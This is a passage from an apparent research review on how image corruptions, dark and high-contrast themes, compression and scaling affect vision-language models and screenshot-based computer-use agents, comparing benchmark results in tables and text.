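A forecast based on synthetic blur would have been roughly right about which model copes better with real blur, but far too optimistic about how much better. Everything that reduced errors on synthetic blur also reduced them on real blur, and the error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues published for ten models correlate at about 0.87 between the two. However, the gain on real blur was only about a third of the gain on synthetic blur.

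The result for French storefronts was nearly the opposite. Error rates doubled, from 27.2% on storefronts in the original country to 56.7% on the French ones, and no augmentation helped much. Hendrycks and colleagues point to differences in architecture and storefront design. They also found that augmentation made little difference on a set of clothing photographs. Mean average precision (higher is better) fell from 77.6 to 39.4 when the garments were small in the picture, and with augmentation it stayed between 37.6 and 39.9.

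The two groups disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Taori and colleagues accept that robustness to a specific synthetic change may predict robustness to a specific natural one, and on ImageNet-R they found 11.2 points of effective robustness from combining DeepAugment and AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that no method they tested helps everywhere. Corruption research seems to transfer when the natural change affects texture and fine detail, as real blur does, and to fail when it affects design, size or arrangement. A skeptic would count zoom and reflow among the changes where it fails. Dark themes are harder to classify, but they somewhat resemble the images in ImageNet-R, which keep the object and change its style.

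### When a filter has the right name

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared the models' scores under the 15 ImageNet-C filters, at severity 3, with scores on real pictures of similar scenes at night and in rain, snow and fog. The average score across the filters correlated with the score on the real pictures at 0.759, and they concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall.

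That figure is not comparable with the 0.24 for ImageNetV2 because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores. A model that is better at the task tends to do better on both tests regardless of its robustness, and Taori and colleagues had removed this effect.

Their results for single conditions are more useful here. Synthetic snow predicted scores in real snow very well (0.867). Synthetic fog predicted scores in real fog poorly (0.349), and worse than synthetic frost did (0.680). The brightness filter was the worst predictor, at 0.270 against real night scenes. This is probably because its code adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to each pixel's brightness, which makes a scene lighter, whereas night makes it darker. The contrast filter has the same mismatch with a high-contrast theme. In both cases the filter's name matches the real condition, but the filter changes the image in the opposite direction.

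Choosing filters to suit the setting would fix some of this. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, argue that general-purpose corruptions overlook problems specific to a domain. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o descriptions of six domains, such as satellite imagery and factory inspection, and had it pick suitable filters for each from a fixed list, such as simulated clouds for satellite pictures. CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, was the most robust on average, but Google's SigLIP had better relative robustness in some specialized domains, so even the ranking of models depended on the setting. None of the six domains was screenshots. Even if screenshots were added, GPT-4o could choose only from the listed filters, none of which can make a page reflow.

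There is also evidence that robustness to one change need not extend to another. Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 corruptions to images of handwritten digits and found that training a network on all but one of them barely improved its accuracy on the one left out. A skeptic would see little reason to expect such training to prepare a network for a redesigned settings page. But AugMix and DeepAugment succeed on unfamiliar corruptions, which shows that sufficiently varied training can carry over and is a reason not to generalize too far from digits.

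Chandhok and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, suspect that models withstand common corruptions because their training data included them. Training on dark themes could likewise have taught a model to read them without making it any better at reading blurred photographs.

### What a skeptic should expect

If this case is right, dark and high-contrast themes should have little effect on agents' performance, because the text stays sharp, the contrast stays high and most elements stay where they were. This is the clearest conflict with the corruption findings, which implied a drop of about 17 points if dark mode acts like inversion. A drop near zero would favor this case, and one above 10 points would be hard to reconcile with it. Themes that rarely appear in training data could still hurt performance.

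Layout and position should matter more than color. Zooming in is a good test because it enlarges the letters, so research on lost detail gives no reason to expect more misses at 150% than at 100%. A skeptic does expect more, since elements move and some leave the visible part of the page. The skeptic also expects clicks to land where the target used to be. Wang and colleagues saw such clicks after zooming out.

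The effects should also differ by model, even among models built on the same base. The three models in GUI-Perturbed all started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and differ only in later training, yet the same page changes affected them to different degrees. This weakens the prediction that agents built on Qwen3-VL will inherit its tolerance for shrunken images. Taori and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary grounding scores are a better basis for choosing between two agents than scores on corrupted photographs.

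## Blur, noise and low contrast on text-dense images

Blur and distortion hurt vision-language models' performance on photographs far more than darkening did. Most of those photographs showed objects or scenes, but a screenshot agent spends much of its time reading text, which can lose less detail before it becomes unreadable. If missing detail caused the losses on photographs, blur and distortion should also be the most harmful corruptions on pages of text, and should do more harm there than on photographs.

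### Eighteen corruptions at matched strength

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested this with a benchmark called OCR-Robust. Most of its questions require a model to read text in an image (optical character recognition, or OCR) and then reason about it, for example to work out a total from a receipt. Without the image, GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions, compared with 41% for models on MMBench, so OCR-Robust better reflects how much an agent depends on the screen.

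It is hard to compare corruptions fairly, because there is no obvious way to say which strength of blur corresponds to which loss of contrast. In a pilot study, Cheng and colleagues adjusted each filter until the changed image lay at a set distance from the original under LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network's internal features to estimate how different two images look to people. They used four distances, from 0.05 to 0.20, and tried 18 corruptions on six models with 100 questions. Their mean relative drop is one minus retention, averaged over models $m$ and strengths $s$:

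$$\text{MRD}(c) = \frac{1}{M\,|S_c|}\sum_{m,s}\left(1 - \frac{A_{m,c,s}}{A_{m}^{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $M$ is the number of models and $|S_c|$ is the number of strengths for corruption $c$.

| Corruption | Mean relative drop |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 0.461 |
| Glass blur | 0.445 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.310 |
| Motion blur | 0.292 |
| Defocus blur | 0.269 |
| Color shift | 0.230 |
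| Gaussian noise | 0.119 |
| Brightness (darkening) | 0.058 |
| Moiré | 0.047 |
| Contrast | 0.044 |

The pilot found the same ordering of corruptions as on photographs. Glass blur hurt performance nearly eight times as much as darkening, even though the two changes were equally strong by LPIPS, so how an image looks is a poor guide to the harm here too. The pilot also directly measured the effect of low contrast, which could only be inferred from VLM-RobustBench, and found it among the least harmful corruptions.

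Low contrast probably does so little harm because it leaves the shape of each letter intact. Even at the harshest ImageNet-C setting, black and white stay about 13 brightness levels apart on a scale of 256, which looks very faint to a person but is enough for a computer to tell them apart. Blur mixes the strokes of a letter with the gaps between them, which makes the letter's shape much harder to recover.

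The small figures in the table are uncertain, though. When Cheng and colleagues strengthened the contrast filter, accuracy rose in 8 of 18 steps, so most of the effect they measured there may be chance. The name "color shift" is also misleading, because the filter moves the red, green and blue parts of the image a few pixels apart, which gives letters colored fringes, and doesn't invert the colors or change the theme.

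### Documents, charts and thirty app screens

For the main test, Cheng and colleagues kept glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, color shift and snow, each at three fixed strengths. They dropped pixelation because it makes characters unrecognizable even at moderate strength. They ran 18 systems on 812 images. Of these images, 482 are documents, receipts, street scenes, handwriting and the like, and 330 are charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

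They report average retention over the 15 conditions, with each value capped at 1, and worst-case retention, which uses only the most harmful condition:

$$\text{WCR} = \frac{\min_{c,s} A_{c,s}}{A^{\text{clean}}}$$

Worst-case retention averaged 0.826 on documents and similar images but only 0.676 on charts and tables. Average retention across the published scores differed much less, at about 0.94 and 0.91. Most conditions therefore did little harm to either group, and charts and tables suffered mainly in a few of them. Color shift was one of the most harmful. At its highest strength, several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on charts and tables. Cheng and colleagues suggest that charts and tables depend on fine visual cues.

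Chance also lowers the minimum of 15 scores, and lowers it more in the smaller group. But 17 of the 18 systems had lower worst-case retention on charts and tables, which is hard to attribute to chance. The exception was a pipeline in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 extracts the text and GPT-5.1 answers from that text alone. It answered only 26% of the questions about clean charts and tables correctly, so it had little accuracy to lose.

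The pilot showed larger losses than the main test. In the pilot, the five corruptions that Cheng and colleagues kept caused an average relative drop of about 0.30, or a retention of about 0.70. In the main test, the five pilot models with published scores retained about 0.93 on documents. Cheng and colleagues chose the main test's fixed strengths to approximate the pilot's, so either the match was loose or the pilot questions depended more on small text. The pilot is useful for ranking corruptions, but not for forecasting how much accuracy a model will lose.

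The document group includes 30 screenshots of phone apps from the Screen2Words collection. Cheng and colleagues publish no separate result for them, and 30 images are too few for a precise one, since at 80% accuracy the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. It is also unclear which group a typical screen resembles. An email is close to a document, but a spreadsheet or settings page is closer to a table, because the reader has to match each value or toggle to its row.

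### From a blurred character to a wrong answer

If blur closes the gaps in a "3" until it looks like an "8", the vision encoder's output may be only slightly off, but the language model must still output one digit. Nothing in the text it writes marks that digit as doubtful, and every sum that uses it is then wrong. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes reading different from recognizing objects, because corruption produces discrete errors that later reasoning amplifies. A dog with a blurred ear is still recognizable from the rest of its body, but the context around an invoice number often doesn't reveal a misread digit.

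Which characters are misread matters more than how many are misread. In *Beyond OCR Accuracy*, Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) applied heavy Gaussian blur (standard deviation 5 pixels) to 4,013 images of signs, packaging and documents. They compared two pipelines that extract text and pass it to the same small language model. They measured reading accuracy by character error rate, roughly the number of corrections a transcript needs divided by the length of the true text.

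| Text extraction | Character error rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR | 0.42 | 42.8% |
| SA-DBNet with TrOCR | 0.46 | 57.5% |

The pipeline that misread more characters answered more questions correctly. Vatsi and colleagues explain that losing one product name or number does more damage than many small errors in text irrelevant to the question. Two pipelines are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation fits how agents work. An agent that reads "Save" as "Sove" will probably still click the right button, but one that confuses invoice 1083 with invoice 1088 may open the wrong file.

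The evidence that reasoning amplifies reading errors is weaker than the argument for it. Cheng and colleagues asked three models to reason step by step before answering. On charts and tables, Qwen3-VL-8B's clean accuracy rose from 49.4% to 76.1%, while its worst-case retention slipped from 0.632 to 0.594. Its worst-case accuracy (clean accuracy times retention) still rose from 31% to 45%, so the lower retention is weak evidence of amplification. Worst-case retention rose for the other two models, and for all three on documents. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped on damaged images as well as clean ones, though accuracy could also fall further because it started higher.

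### Filters applied to screenshots

Zhao and colleagues tested their four filters on ScreenSpot-v2, a set of 1,272 grounding tasks from phones, desktops and websites. Gaussian blur caused the largest drop, lowering OS-Atlas's accuracy by 5.27 points from about 82% on clean images. Noise, color jitter and contrast all caused smaller drops. This is the familiar order, with blur doing more harm than contrast, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how strong their filters were, so the 5.27-point drop can't be compared with losses on documents.

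Ran and Zhao (2026) do give their settings in *MissClick*. As a control, they tested two of the same models on ordinary ScreenSpot-v2 screenshots after JPEG compression at quality 75 or a very mild Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel and a filter 3 pixels wide.

| Screenshots | OS-Atlas | UGround |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.20% | 88.29% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 79.25% | 87.50% |
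| Mild blur | 80.82% | 87.66% |

UGround lost almost nothing, about ten tasks for JPEG and eight for blur, while OS-Atlas lost about 63 and 43. Both models come from Qwen2-VL, but as with the three models in GUI-Perturbed, a shared base did not make them equally robust. The difference presumably comes from their later training or from how they express a location (OS-Atlas outputs a box and UGround a point).

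*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested a much stronger blur, with a standard deviation of 12 pixels, which makes ordinary interface text illegible. Models had to find elements by their relation to others, such as the button to the right of "Save". Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell only from 22.0% to 16.7%, compared with 6.5% on a blank image. Jahin and Parvez infer that grounding relies more on overall layout than on reading labels, though they caution that blur alone can't separate failures of reading from other failures.

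Another control weakens this inference. When they swapped in a screenshot from a different question of the same type, the model still scored 14.8%. It could apparently hit many targets based only on where elements usually appear, perhaps because 704 of the 994 items use artificial screens with a fixed visual style. The correct screenshot therefore added only 7.2 points over a wrong one, and blur removed 5.3 of those points. By that measure, blur destroyed about three quarters of the useful information in the image.

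RealGUINoise provides the newest evidence on live agents. Wu and colleagues tested seven agents, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, and found that two visual changes, "Blur Grayscale" and "Night Washout", caused almost no loss of completed tasks. However, some of these agents also read the page's code or other structured text, which blur doesn't affect, and a task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. The result suggests that mild visual damage rarely prevents agents from completing a task, but it is weak evidence about agents that work from pixels alone.

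### When the damage is severe

Models can fail badly at locating an element when the image is poor enough. In *GlassGround*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) displayed screenshots on real phones and photographed them with four wearable devices, such as smart glasses, in four kinds of lighting. The 3,250 instructions and their targets stayed the same. To separate the causes of failure, they also shrank the original screenshots to the size the camera saw, then made a second version that added the camera's viewing angle and background.

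| Image | Ten open models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screenshot | 94.8% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Shrunk | 85.4% | 90.1% | 86.6% |
| Camera's angle and background | 77.7% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Camera image | 48.5% | 70.3% | 58.4% |

The last step only replaces the digital pixels of the phone's screen with photographed ones, and it lowered the score in every column by 24 to 31 points. The photographs contain reflections, dark bands and washed-out text, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the contribution of each. Severity clearly matters. Through a Quest 3 headset under an indoor lamp, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 95.2%, almost as well as on the original screenshots. In direct sunlight it scored 69.2%. The two closed models were tested on a 500-task subset.

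The effect also depended on target size. For the open models, that last step lowered scores by about 35 points when the target was 20 pixels across, but by only 8 points at 200 pixels. Enlarging the area around the model's first guess and asking again helped overall but left this part of the loss almost unchanged, since enlarging a blurred label doesn't make it readable.

Clean accuracy poorly predicted which open model would be most accurate on camera images. Qwen3.8-27B ranked last of the ten on original screenshots and first on camera images, while Muse Glimmer-30B fell from second place to last. The clean scores were within 4.3 points of each other, too close to separate the models well. These results count against the skeptic's advice to choose agents by their ordinary grounding scores, at least when the images are badly degraded and the candidates all do well on clean ones.

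### Reading and locating

Blur is likely to hurt reading more than locating. A button's outline, color and position survive a blur that erases its label. A click can also land anywhere on a wide button, whereas one misread digit makes an account number wrong. And the instruction often gives the label to look for. A model told to click "Notifications" only has to find the best match among the labels on the screen, perhaps from the word's length and first letter, while a model asked to report an account number gets no such help.

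These advantages shrink for small elements and for repeated ones, such as identical switches that only their labels tell apart.

The measured difference between reading and clicking is smaller than the pilot figures suggest. Average retention on OCR-Robust's documents was about 94%. Under the mild blur in MissClick, OS-Atlas kept 96% of its clean accuracy and UGround 99%. The filters, images and models all differ, so the remaining gap could easily come from those differences rather than the task. None of these studies directly tested this by asking the same model both to read and to click on the same blurred screenshots.

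### Corruption on real screens

Most of the corruptions in the pilot never occur in an ordinary desktop agent's screenshots, because those screenshots don't come from a camera. The pilot's results help show what models depend on, and Cheng and colleagues state that they do not aim to simulate real-world degradation.

Windows mildly blurs the text of some older programs when the user raises the display scaling, because it enlarges them as images. The blur in MissClick is probably closer to this than the blurs with standard deviations of 5 or 12 pixels, and it lowered scores by 0.6 to 3.4 points.

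Compression is the most realistic corruption, because harnesses may save screenshots as JPEG files and remote-desktop software compresses the picture to save bandwidth. JPEG divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and stores the finest variations within each block least accurately. The sharp edge of a letter on a flat background depends on those variations, so faint ripples appear around the text.

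The Qwen3-VL models lost only 0.3 points on photographs compressed to JPEG quality 20. OS-Atlas lost 5 points on screenshots at quality 75, which is far gentler compression. A forecast from the photograph results would therefore have been much too optimistic for OS-Atlas, but about right for UGround.

Compression also did fairly little harm to a newer model's performance. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tested agents that operate household devices from images, and used compression partly to imitate transmission over a slow connection. Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in 55.0% of cases on clean images, 53.3% at compression quality 50 and 51.1% at quality 20. Strong blur again did much more harm than compression, with a Gaussian blur of standard deviation 5 pixels reducing the success rate to 38.5%. The task is somewhat similar to using a screen because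 the device controls include small icons and labels.

JPEG files only approximate the images a remote desktop sends. Some remote-desktop systems send a rough picture first and sharpen it once the screen stops changing. An agent that takes its screenshot immediately after a click could capture the rough version, so waiting a moment might help more than using a more robust model.

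## Color inversion, dark mode and high-contrast themes

Inverting an image replaces each pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1 with $1 - v$. This destroys no detail, since a second inversion restores the original. A model that fails on an inverted screenshot therefore had all the information it needed, whereas heavy blur removes some of that information. A dark theme also keeps the letters sharp, so unless its text is too faint, a failure in dark mode should come from what the model learned about colors rather than from missing detail.

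The two forecasts for agents differ most on color. If dark mode acts like inversion, an agent's hit rate should drop by about 17 points, but the skeptic expects almost no drop.

### Negatives of digits and traffic signs

Researchers noticed problems with color inversion well before today's vision-language models. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained small image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives. They also asked ten people to sort traffic signs.

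| Pictures | Classified by | Ordinary | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Network | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| Small photos of animals and vehicles | Network | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| Traffic signs in color | Network | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| Traffic signs in gray | Network | 98.1% | 12.3% |
| Traffic signs in color | People | 98.5% | 97.3% |

People hardly noticed the change, but the network's accuracy on signs fell most of the way to 3.8%, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy fell just as far on the gray signs, which have no hue, so the damage must come from swapping light and dark. The inversion and grayscale results in VLM-RobustBench support the same conclusion.

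The network kept 57% of its accuracy on the small photos but only 13% on the signs. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to variety in the training pictures. Birds come in many colors, so a network that learns "bird" has to rely less on color, whereas stop signs look much alike. More training pictures alone did not help. When the researchers added shifted and mirrored digits to the training set, accuracy on negative images of digits fell from 34.7% to 12.4%.

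These networks were tiny by current standards and used images about 30 pixels wide. But the explanation suggests that a model should cope with dark mode if its training screenshots included plenty of dark interfaces, and should have more trouble with color schemes it has rarely seen, whatever their contrast. Neither side quite made this prediction.

### Searching for a saved picture of a button

The simplest way for software to find a button is to search the screen for a saved picture of it. *AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that partly relies on this method. The tool records a person doing a task once and later repeats the clicks without running any AI model. Its results show how much dark mode changes the pixels and how little it moves the elements, but they can't show how a vision-language model performs in dark mode.

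For each click, the tool first looks for a 96×96-pixel picture of the target near its recorded position (Layer 1). If nothing matches well enough, it searches the whole monitor for a 240×160-pixel picture that includes the target's surroundings (Layer 2). If that also fails, it clicks at the recorded position, stored as a fraction of the monitor's width and height (Layer 3).

A match normally means that the saved picture $T$ and a patch of the screen $I$ have a correlation of at least 0.92. With bars for averages, the correlation is

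$$R = \frac{\sum_i (T_i - \bar{T})(I_i - \bar{I})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (T_i - \bar{T})^2 \, \sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})^2}}$$

If a contrast filter turns every pixel value $T_i$ into $aT_i + b$, with $a > 0$, the factor $a$ cancels and $R$ stays at 1. Apart from rounding, even the strongest ImageNet-C contrast setting would leave the match intact, although a person could barely read the result. Inversion makes $a$ equal to −1, which drops $R$ to −1, the lowest possible score. A dark theme also puts light letters on a dark background, so although it isn't an exact inversion, the correlation usually falls far below 0.92.

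Song and colleagues ran three recorded tasks three times each, in a notes app, a music player and a messenger, both in the original conditions and in system-wide dark mode. Each condition had 39 click targets.

| Layer | How it finds the target | Original | Dark mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small picture, near the old position | 74.4% | 0% |
| 2 | Larger picture, anywhere on the monitor | 12.8% | 5.1% |
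| 3 | Recorded position | 12.8% | 94.9% |

The two picture searches together found 34 of the 39 targets in the original conditions and 2 in dark mode. All nine dark-mode runs still finished because the recorded positions remained correct.

That success depends on favorable conditions. The tool ran on the same Mac that made the recording, and before clicking it tries to restore each window to its recorded size and position. One of its built-in checks is also easier to pass in dark mode, because it confirms that the saved image of the target is gone after the click, and in dark mode that image was usually missing before the click. Even so, clicking at the old positions would not have worked if dark mode had rearranged the screens, so the result supports treating dark mode as a purely photometric change.

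### Agents in a dark theme

Vision-language models don't compare pixels so literally. The most detailed test of how they handle dark themes is *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities. It provides six small browser apps: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. Settings files control their colors, fonts and content, so the same task can run in a light, dark or black-and-white theme. The browser re-renders each version.

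Seven agents attempted fifteen simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, in more than 10,000 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the apps ended in exactly the intended state. The appendix gives success rates by theme for six of the agents.

| Agent | Default (light) | Dark | Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 81% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 69% | 77% |
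| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% | 42% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21% | 12% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2% | 1% | 4% |

UI-TARS, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, lost 36 of its 41 points in the dark theme. Ullrich and colleagues write that this trend does not hold for the other agents. This is true of the size of the loss, but four of the other five agents also did worse in the dark theme. The trials work out at roughly a dozen for each combination of agent, app version and task, so chance could explain the smaller differences. Chance is a less convincing explanation for Kimi-VL, which lost more than 40% of its successes.

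The agents also received different inputs. UI-TARS worked from screenshots alone, while all the others also received the accessibility tree, which a dark theme leaves unchanged. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o completed every trial in both themes when it had the tree, but only 11% in each theme from screenshots alone. Its steady score in the main test is therefore weak evidence about its vision, and its screenshot-only score was too low to fall much further. UI-TARS was the only agent in the study that both depended on screenshots and did well enough in the light theme for a loss to show.

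In the dark theme, UI-TARS opened an app unrelated to the task about 50% of the time, compared with 5% in the default theme. It also got stuck repeating actions about 2.2 times per run, up from 1.2. Ullrich and colleagues count the wrong apps as misunderstandings of the user's intent, but the instructions were the same in both themes, so it seems more likely that UI-TARS misread the screen or clicked in the wrong place. This fits the prediction from corruption research that inverted colors should hurt perception more than reasoning.

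However, UI-TARS produced fewer invalid actions in the dark theme (0.71 per run) than in the default one (2.12). This probably doesn't mean it behaved better, because its most common invalid actions include "finished", its signal that a task is complete, and an agent stuck in a loop is less likely to send it.

### Low contrast as the explanation

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that UI-TARS did badly because the dark theme has lower contrast. Their own test of screen resolution counts against this.

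| Screen resolution | Default theme | Dark theme | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920×1080 | 69% | 6% | 63 |
| 1280×720 | 63% | 61% | 2 |
| 480×320 | 48% | 47% | 1 |

(The default scores are mostly higher than the 41% in the main test, so the two tests presumably used different sets of tasks.)

Faint text is unlikely to explain why the dark theme hurt UI-TARS. The theme has the same colors at every resolution, so text too faint to read should have hurt at 1280×720 as well, but the score there fell by only 2 points. Low contrast also did little harm on documents.

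Low contrast could still have contributed alongside another factor, such as small text. If the software shrank the largest screenshots before the model saw them, the letters might have been both small and faint. Small letters alone can't have been the problem, because UI-TARS did best at 1920×1080 in the default theme.

Unfamiliar colors aren't a sufficient explanation either. In another experiment, Ullrich and colleagues recolored the to-do app with three palettes popular on a design website, and UI-TARS completed every trial. Those trials covered only three tasks, and none of the palettes is described as dark, so they don't rule out a problem with light text on dark backgrounds.

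Failure to choose the right app from the menu might explain the pattern. Ullrich and colleagues applied each theme to all six apps at once. If UI-TARS could not pick the right app from a dark menu at 1920×1080, it would fail most tasks however well it could read the apps. The large number of wrong-app errors fits this explanation, but the published results don't isolate that step.

Whatever the cause, neither forecast fits both results. With the same model and theme, the success rate fell by 63 points on the larger screen, far more than the 17 implied by inversion, and by 2 points on the smaller one, about what the skeptic expected. Part of the excess over 17 points could arise because a task needs several correct clicks, while the 17-point figure is for a single click. The corruption findings would also have suggested the wrong remedy. They imply that higher resolution is safer, but in this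 dark theme UI-TARS succeeded on 6% of tasks on the larger screen and 61% on the smaller one.

### Seeing an item and choosing it

The agent had a definite target in all of these tests. Many real requests are looser, such as finding a good hotel, and for those a change of color can affect the outcome even when the agent reads everything correctly.

In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. On each page they changed the appearance of one item but kept its text the same. Four agents then scrolled through the page and clicked on whatever they judged best, with 50 trials for each version. Giving the item one of seven bright background colors raised the share of trials in which agents clicked it by an average of 11.7 percentage points.

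Yu and colleagues call these backgrounds high-contrast because they contrast with the rest of the page. The backgrounds usually reduce the contrast between an item's text and the color behind it. On the Booking page, the near-black text has a contrast ratio of about 17:1 on white but about 6:1 on their green. An attractive background can therefore make an item slightly harder to read, unlike a high-contrast theme, which increases the contrast of text.

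Yu and colleagues also measured how often an agent's written reasoning mentioned the item, to find out whether the agent had noticed it. Agents had instructions to describe every item visible on the screen before acting, so this is a reasonable check.

| Agent | Change to the item | Clicked | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | None | 28% | 41% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | Green background | 77% | 40% |
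| GLM-4.1V-9B | Purple background | 6% | 39% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | None | 36% | 65% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | Purple background | 45% | 72% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | Whole item blurred | 2% | 6% |

Blurring the whole item made OpenAI's agent stop clicking it and stop mentioning it, consistent with a failure of perception. Color instead changed GLM-4.1V's choice. It mentioned the item about equally often on white, green and purple, but clicked it in 28%, 77% and 6% of trials, respectively. The same purple (which is not one of the seven colors in the average) made OpenAI's agent slightly more likely to click, so bright colors don't consistently attract agents.

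The mention rate is an imperfect measure. GLM-4.1V clicked the green item in 77% of trials but mentioned it in only 40%, so in at least 37% of trials it clicked the item without mentioning it. It may have read the item without writing about it, or clicked on the most conspicuous part of the page.

A dark theme recolors the whole page, so it should disturb these choices less than highlighting one item does. The exception would be an element that ignores the theme, such as a white advertisement that blends into a white page but may be the brightest thing on the screen in dark mode. Yu and colleagues did not test this. Corruption benchmarks could not have predicted it, because their questions have one right answer and a shift between two acceptable hotels would never count as an error.

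### Dark mode on newer agents

The models in OpenApps date from 2025 or earlier, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) tests phone agents, including proprietary ones, on the same tasks in five versions: the original, a Chinese translation, a reworded instruction, a dark theme and a tablet layout. The tablet layout caused the largest drop for every model, and many open-source agents completed almost no tasks in it. This supports the skeptic's claim that layout matters more than color. The dark theme may still have hurt performance, but less than the tablet layout did.

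RealGUINoise tested newer models, and its "Night Washout" change did them almost no harm. Judging by its name, this change was probably a dim, faded screen, which is closer to a contrast filter than to a redrawn dark theme. Wu and colleagues also found that agents that click by coordinates, including one running on Claude Opus 4.8, lost relatively little performance under visual changes, while several that select elements from a list lost more. Having a list of elements therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will withstand visual changes. But the visual category also includes overlays and larger fonts, and Wu and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because the agents differ in many other ways.

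An older benchmark, *B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024), includes dark mode but does not test its effect separately. It has 45 Android device configurations, which can differ in dark mode, wallpaper, language, icon size and device type. The experiments that changed one setting at a time covered only icon position, display density and language. The agents in those experiments also worked from text descriptions of the screen, so dark mode would probably have made no difference to them.

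No published result appears to isolate the effect of dark mode on the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google when they work from screenshots alone. None of the studies described here ran the most direct test, which would give the same agent a light screen, the same screen in a dark theme, and an inverted copy of the light screen. If performance fell by similar amounts on the dark and inverted versions across many models, inversion would be a useful stand-in for dark mode.

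### High-contrast themes

Windows contrast themes change more than a dark theme does. They reduce the interface to a few strongly contrasting colors, and the browser overrides the page's own colors. Text becomes easier to read, but color cues may disappear, such as the blue fill that marks the main button in a dialog or the red of a warning.

No published study appears to have tested a screenshot agent under an operating system's high-contrast theme. This is surprising, because people with low vision use these themes and might benefit a good deal from an agent. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), which examines how well computer-use agents serve people with disabilities, gives agents prompts for an ordinary Windows desktop, for keyboard-only control on behalf of a blind user, and for a display enlarged to 150%, but not for a contrast theme. Wang and colleagues, in GUI-Perturbed, list dark mode among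 the variations that every user encounters, but their style variant doesn't isolate dark mode or a contrast theme. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) more broadly criticizes robustness studies for concentrating on artificial or temporary changes and neglecting settings that a user keeps permanently.

The closest substitute is the black-and-white theme in OpenApps. Five of the six agents did slightly better with it than with the default theme, and the average gain was about 2 points. UI-TARS, the agent without the accessibility tree, gained 1 point, but in the resolution test the theme lowered its score by 5 to 11 points. So removing color seems to do little harm, and it did far less than the dark theme did at 1920×1080.

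The benefit of stronger text was probably small because the default text was already easy to read. In the sample settings file for the calendar, body text is dark gray on white, with a contrast ratio of about 15:1. Links have a ratio of only about 3.4:1, so there was more room to improve them. An interface full of pale gray labels would be a better test of whether a high-contrast theme helps.

This evidence suggests that a black-on-white contrast theme should cause few failures. The forecast is much less certain for themes with light text on black, which swap light and dark, as UI-TARS's dark theme did, and also use palettes that are probably rare in training data. By Hosseini and colleagues' reasoning, that rarity could matter more than legibility, so a model might still fail on a screen designed to be as readable as possible for people.

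A first test would not take much work, because common browser automation tools can already switch a page to a dark color scheme or imitate the forced colors of a Windows contrast theme. A tester could take an existing set of grounding tasks on live or saved web pages, render each page under both settings, check whether any target had moved, and score the same models again. The tester could also include an inverted copy of each original screenshot with almost no extra work.

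## Resolution, zoom and font scaling

Unlike a dark theme, which usually leaves every button in place, a change of scale can shrink the letters, move the buttons, or both. Lower resolution is an image corruption, but changes to browser zoom or font size are not, because they make the software redraw the page. People often use "lower resolution", "zoomed out" and "smaller text" interchangeably.

### Three ways to make text smaller

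A model that uses one token per 28×28-pixel patch needs about 2,700 tokens (69 columns by 39 rows) to cover a 1920×1080 screenshot of a web page with 16-pixel text.

If the harness cuts the screenshot to a total of 200,704 pixels, both sides shrink by the same factor:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{200{,}704}{1920 \times 1080}} \approx 0.31$$

The image now has at most 256 tokens, and the text is about 5 pixels tall. The layout is unchanged, but each token covers an area that was 90 pixels wide on the original screen. A small checkbox and the start of its label could both fall inside one token.

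At 70% zoom, the browser redraws 16-pixel text sharply at 11.2 pixels. Buttons shrink to about half their area. Roughly twice as much of the page fits in the window, and a flexible layout may rearrange to use the extra width.

Reducing only the font size does not resize pictures or icons, though buttons sized to fit their labels may shrink. Under GUI-Perturbed's rule, 16-pixel text becomes 12.8 pixels and 12-pixel text becomes 11 pixels, the minimum. As published, the rule would enlarge 10-pixel text to 11 pixels.

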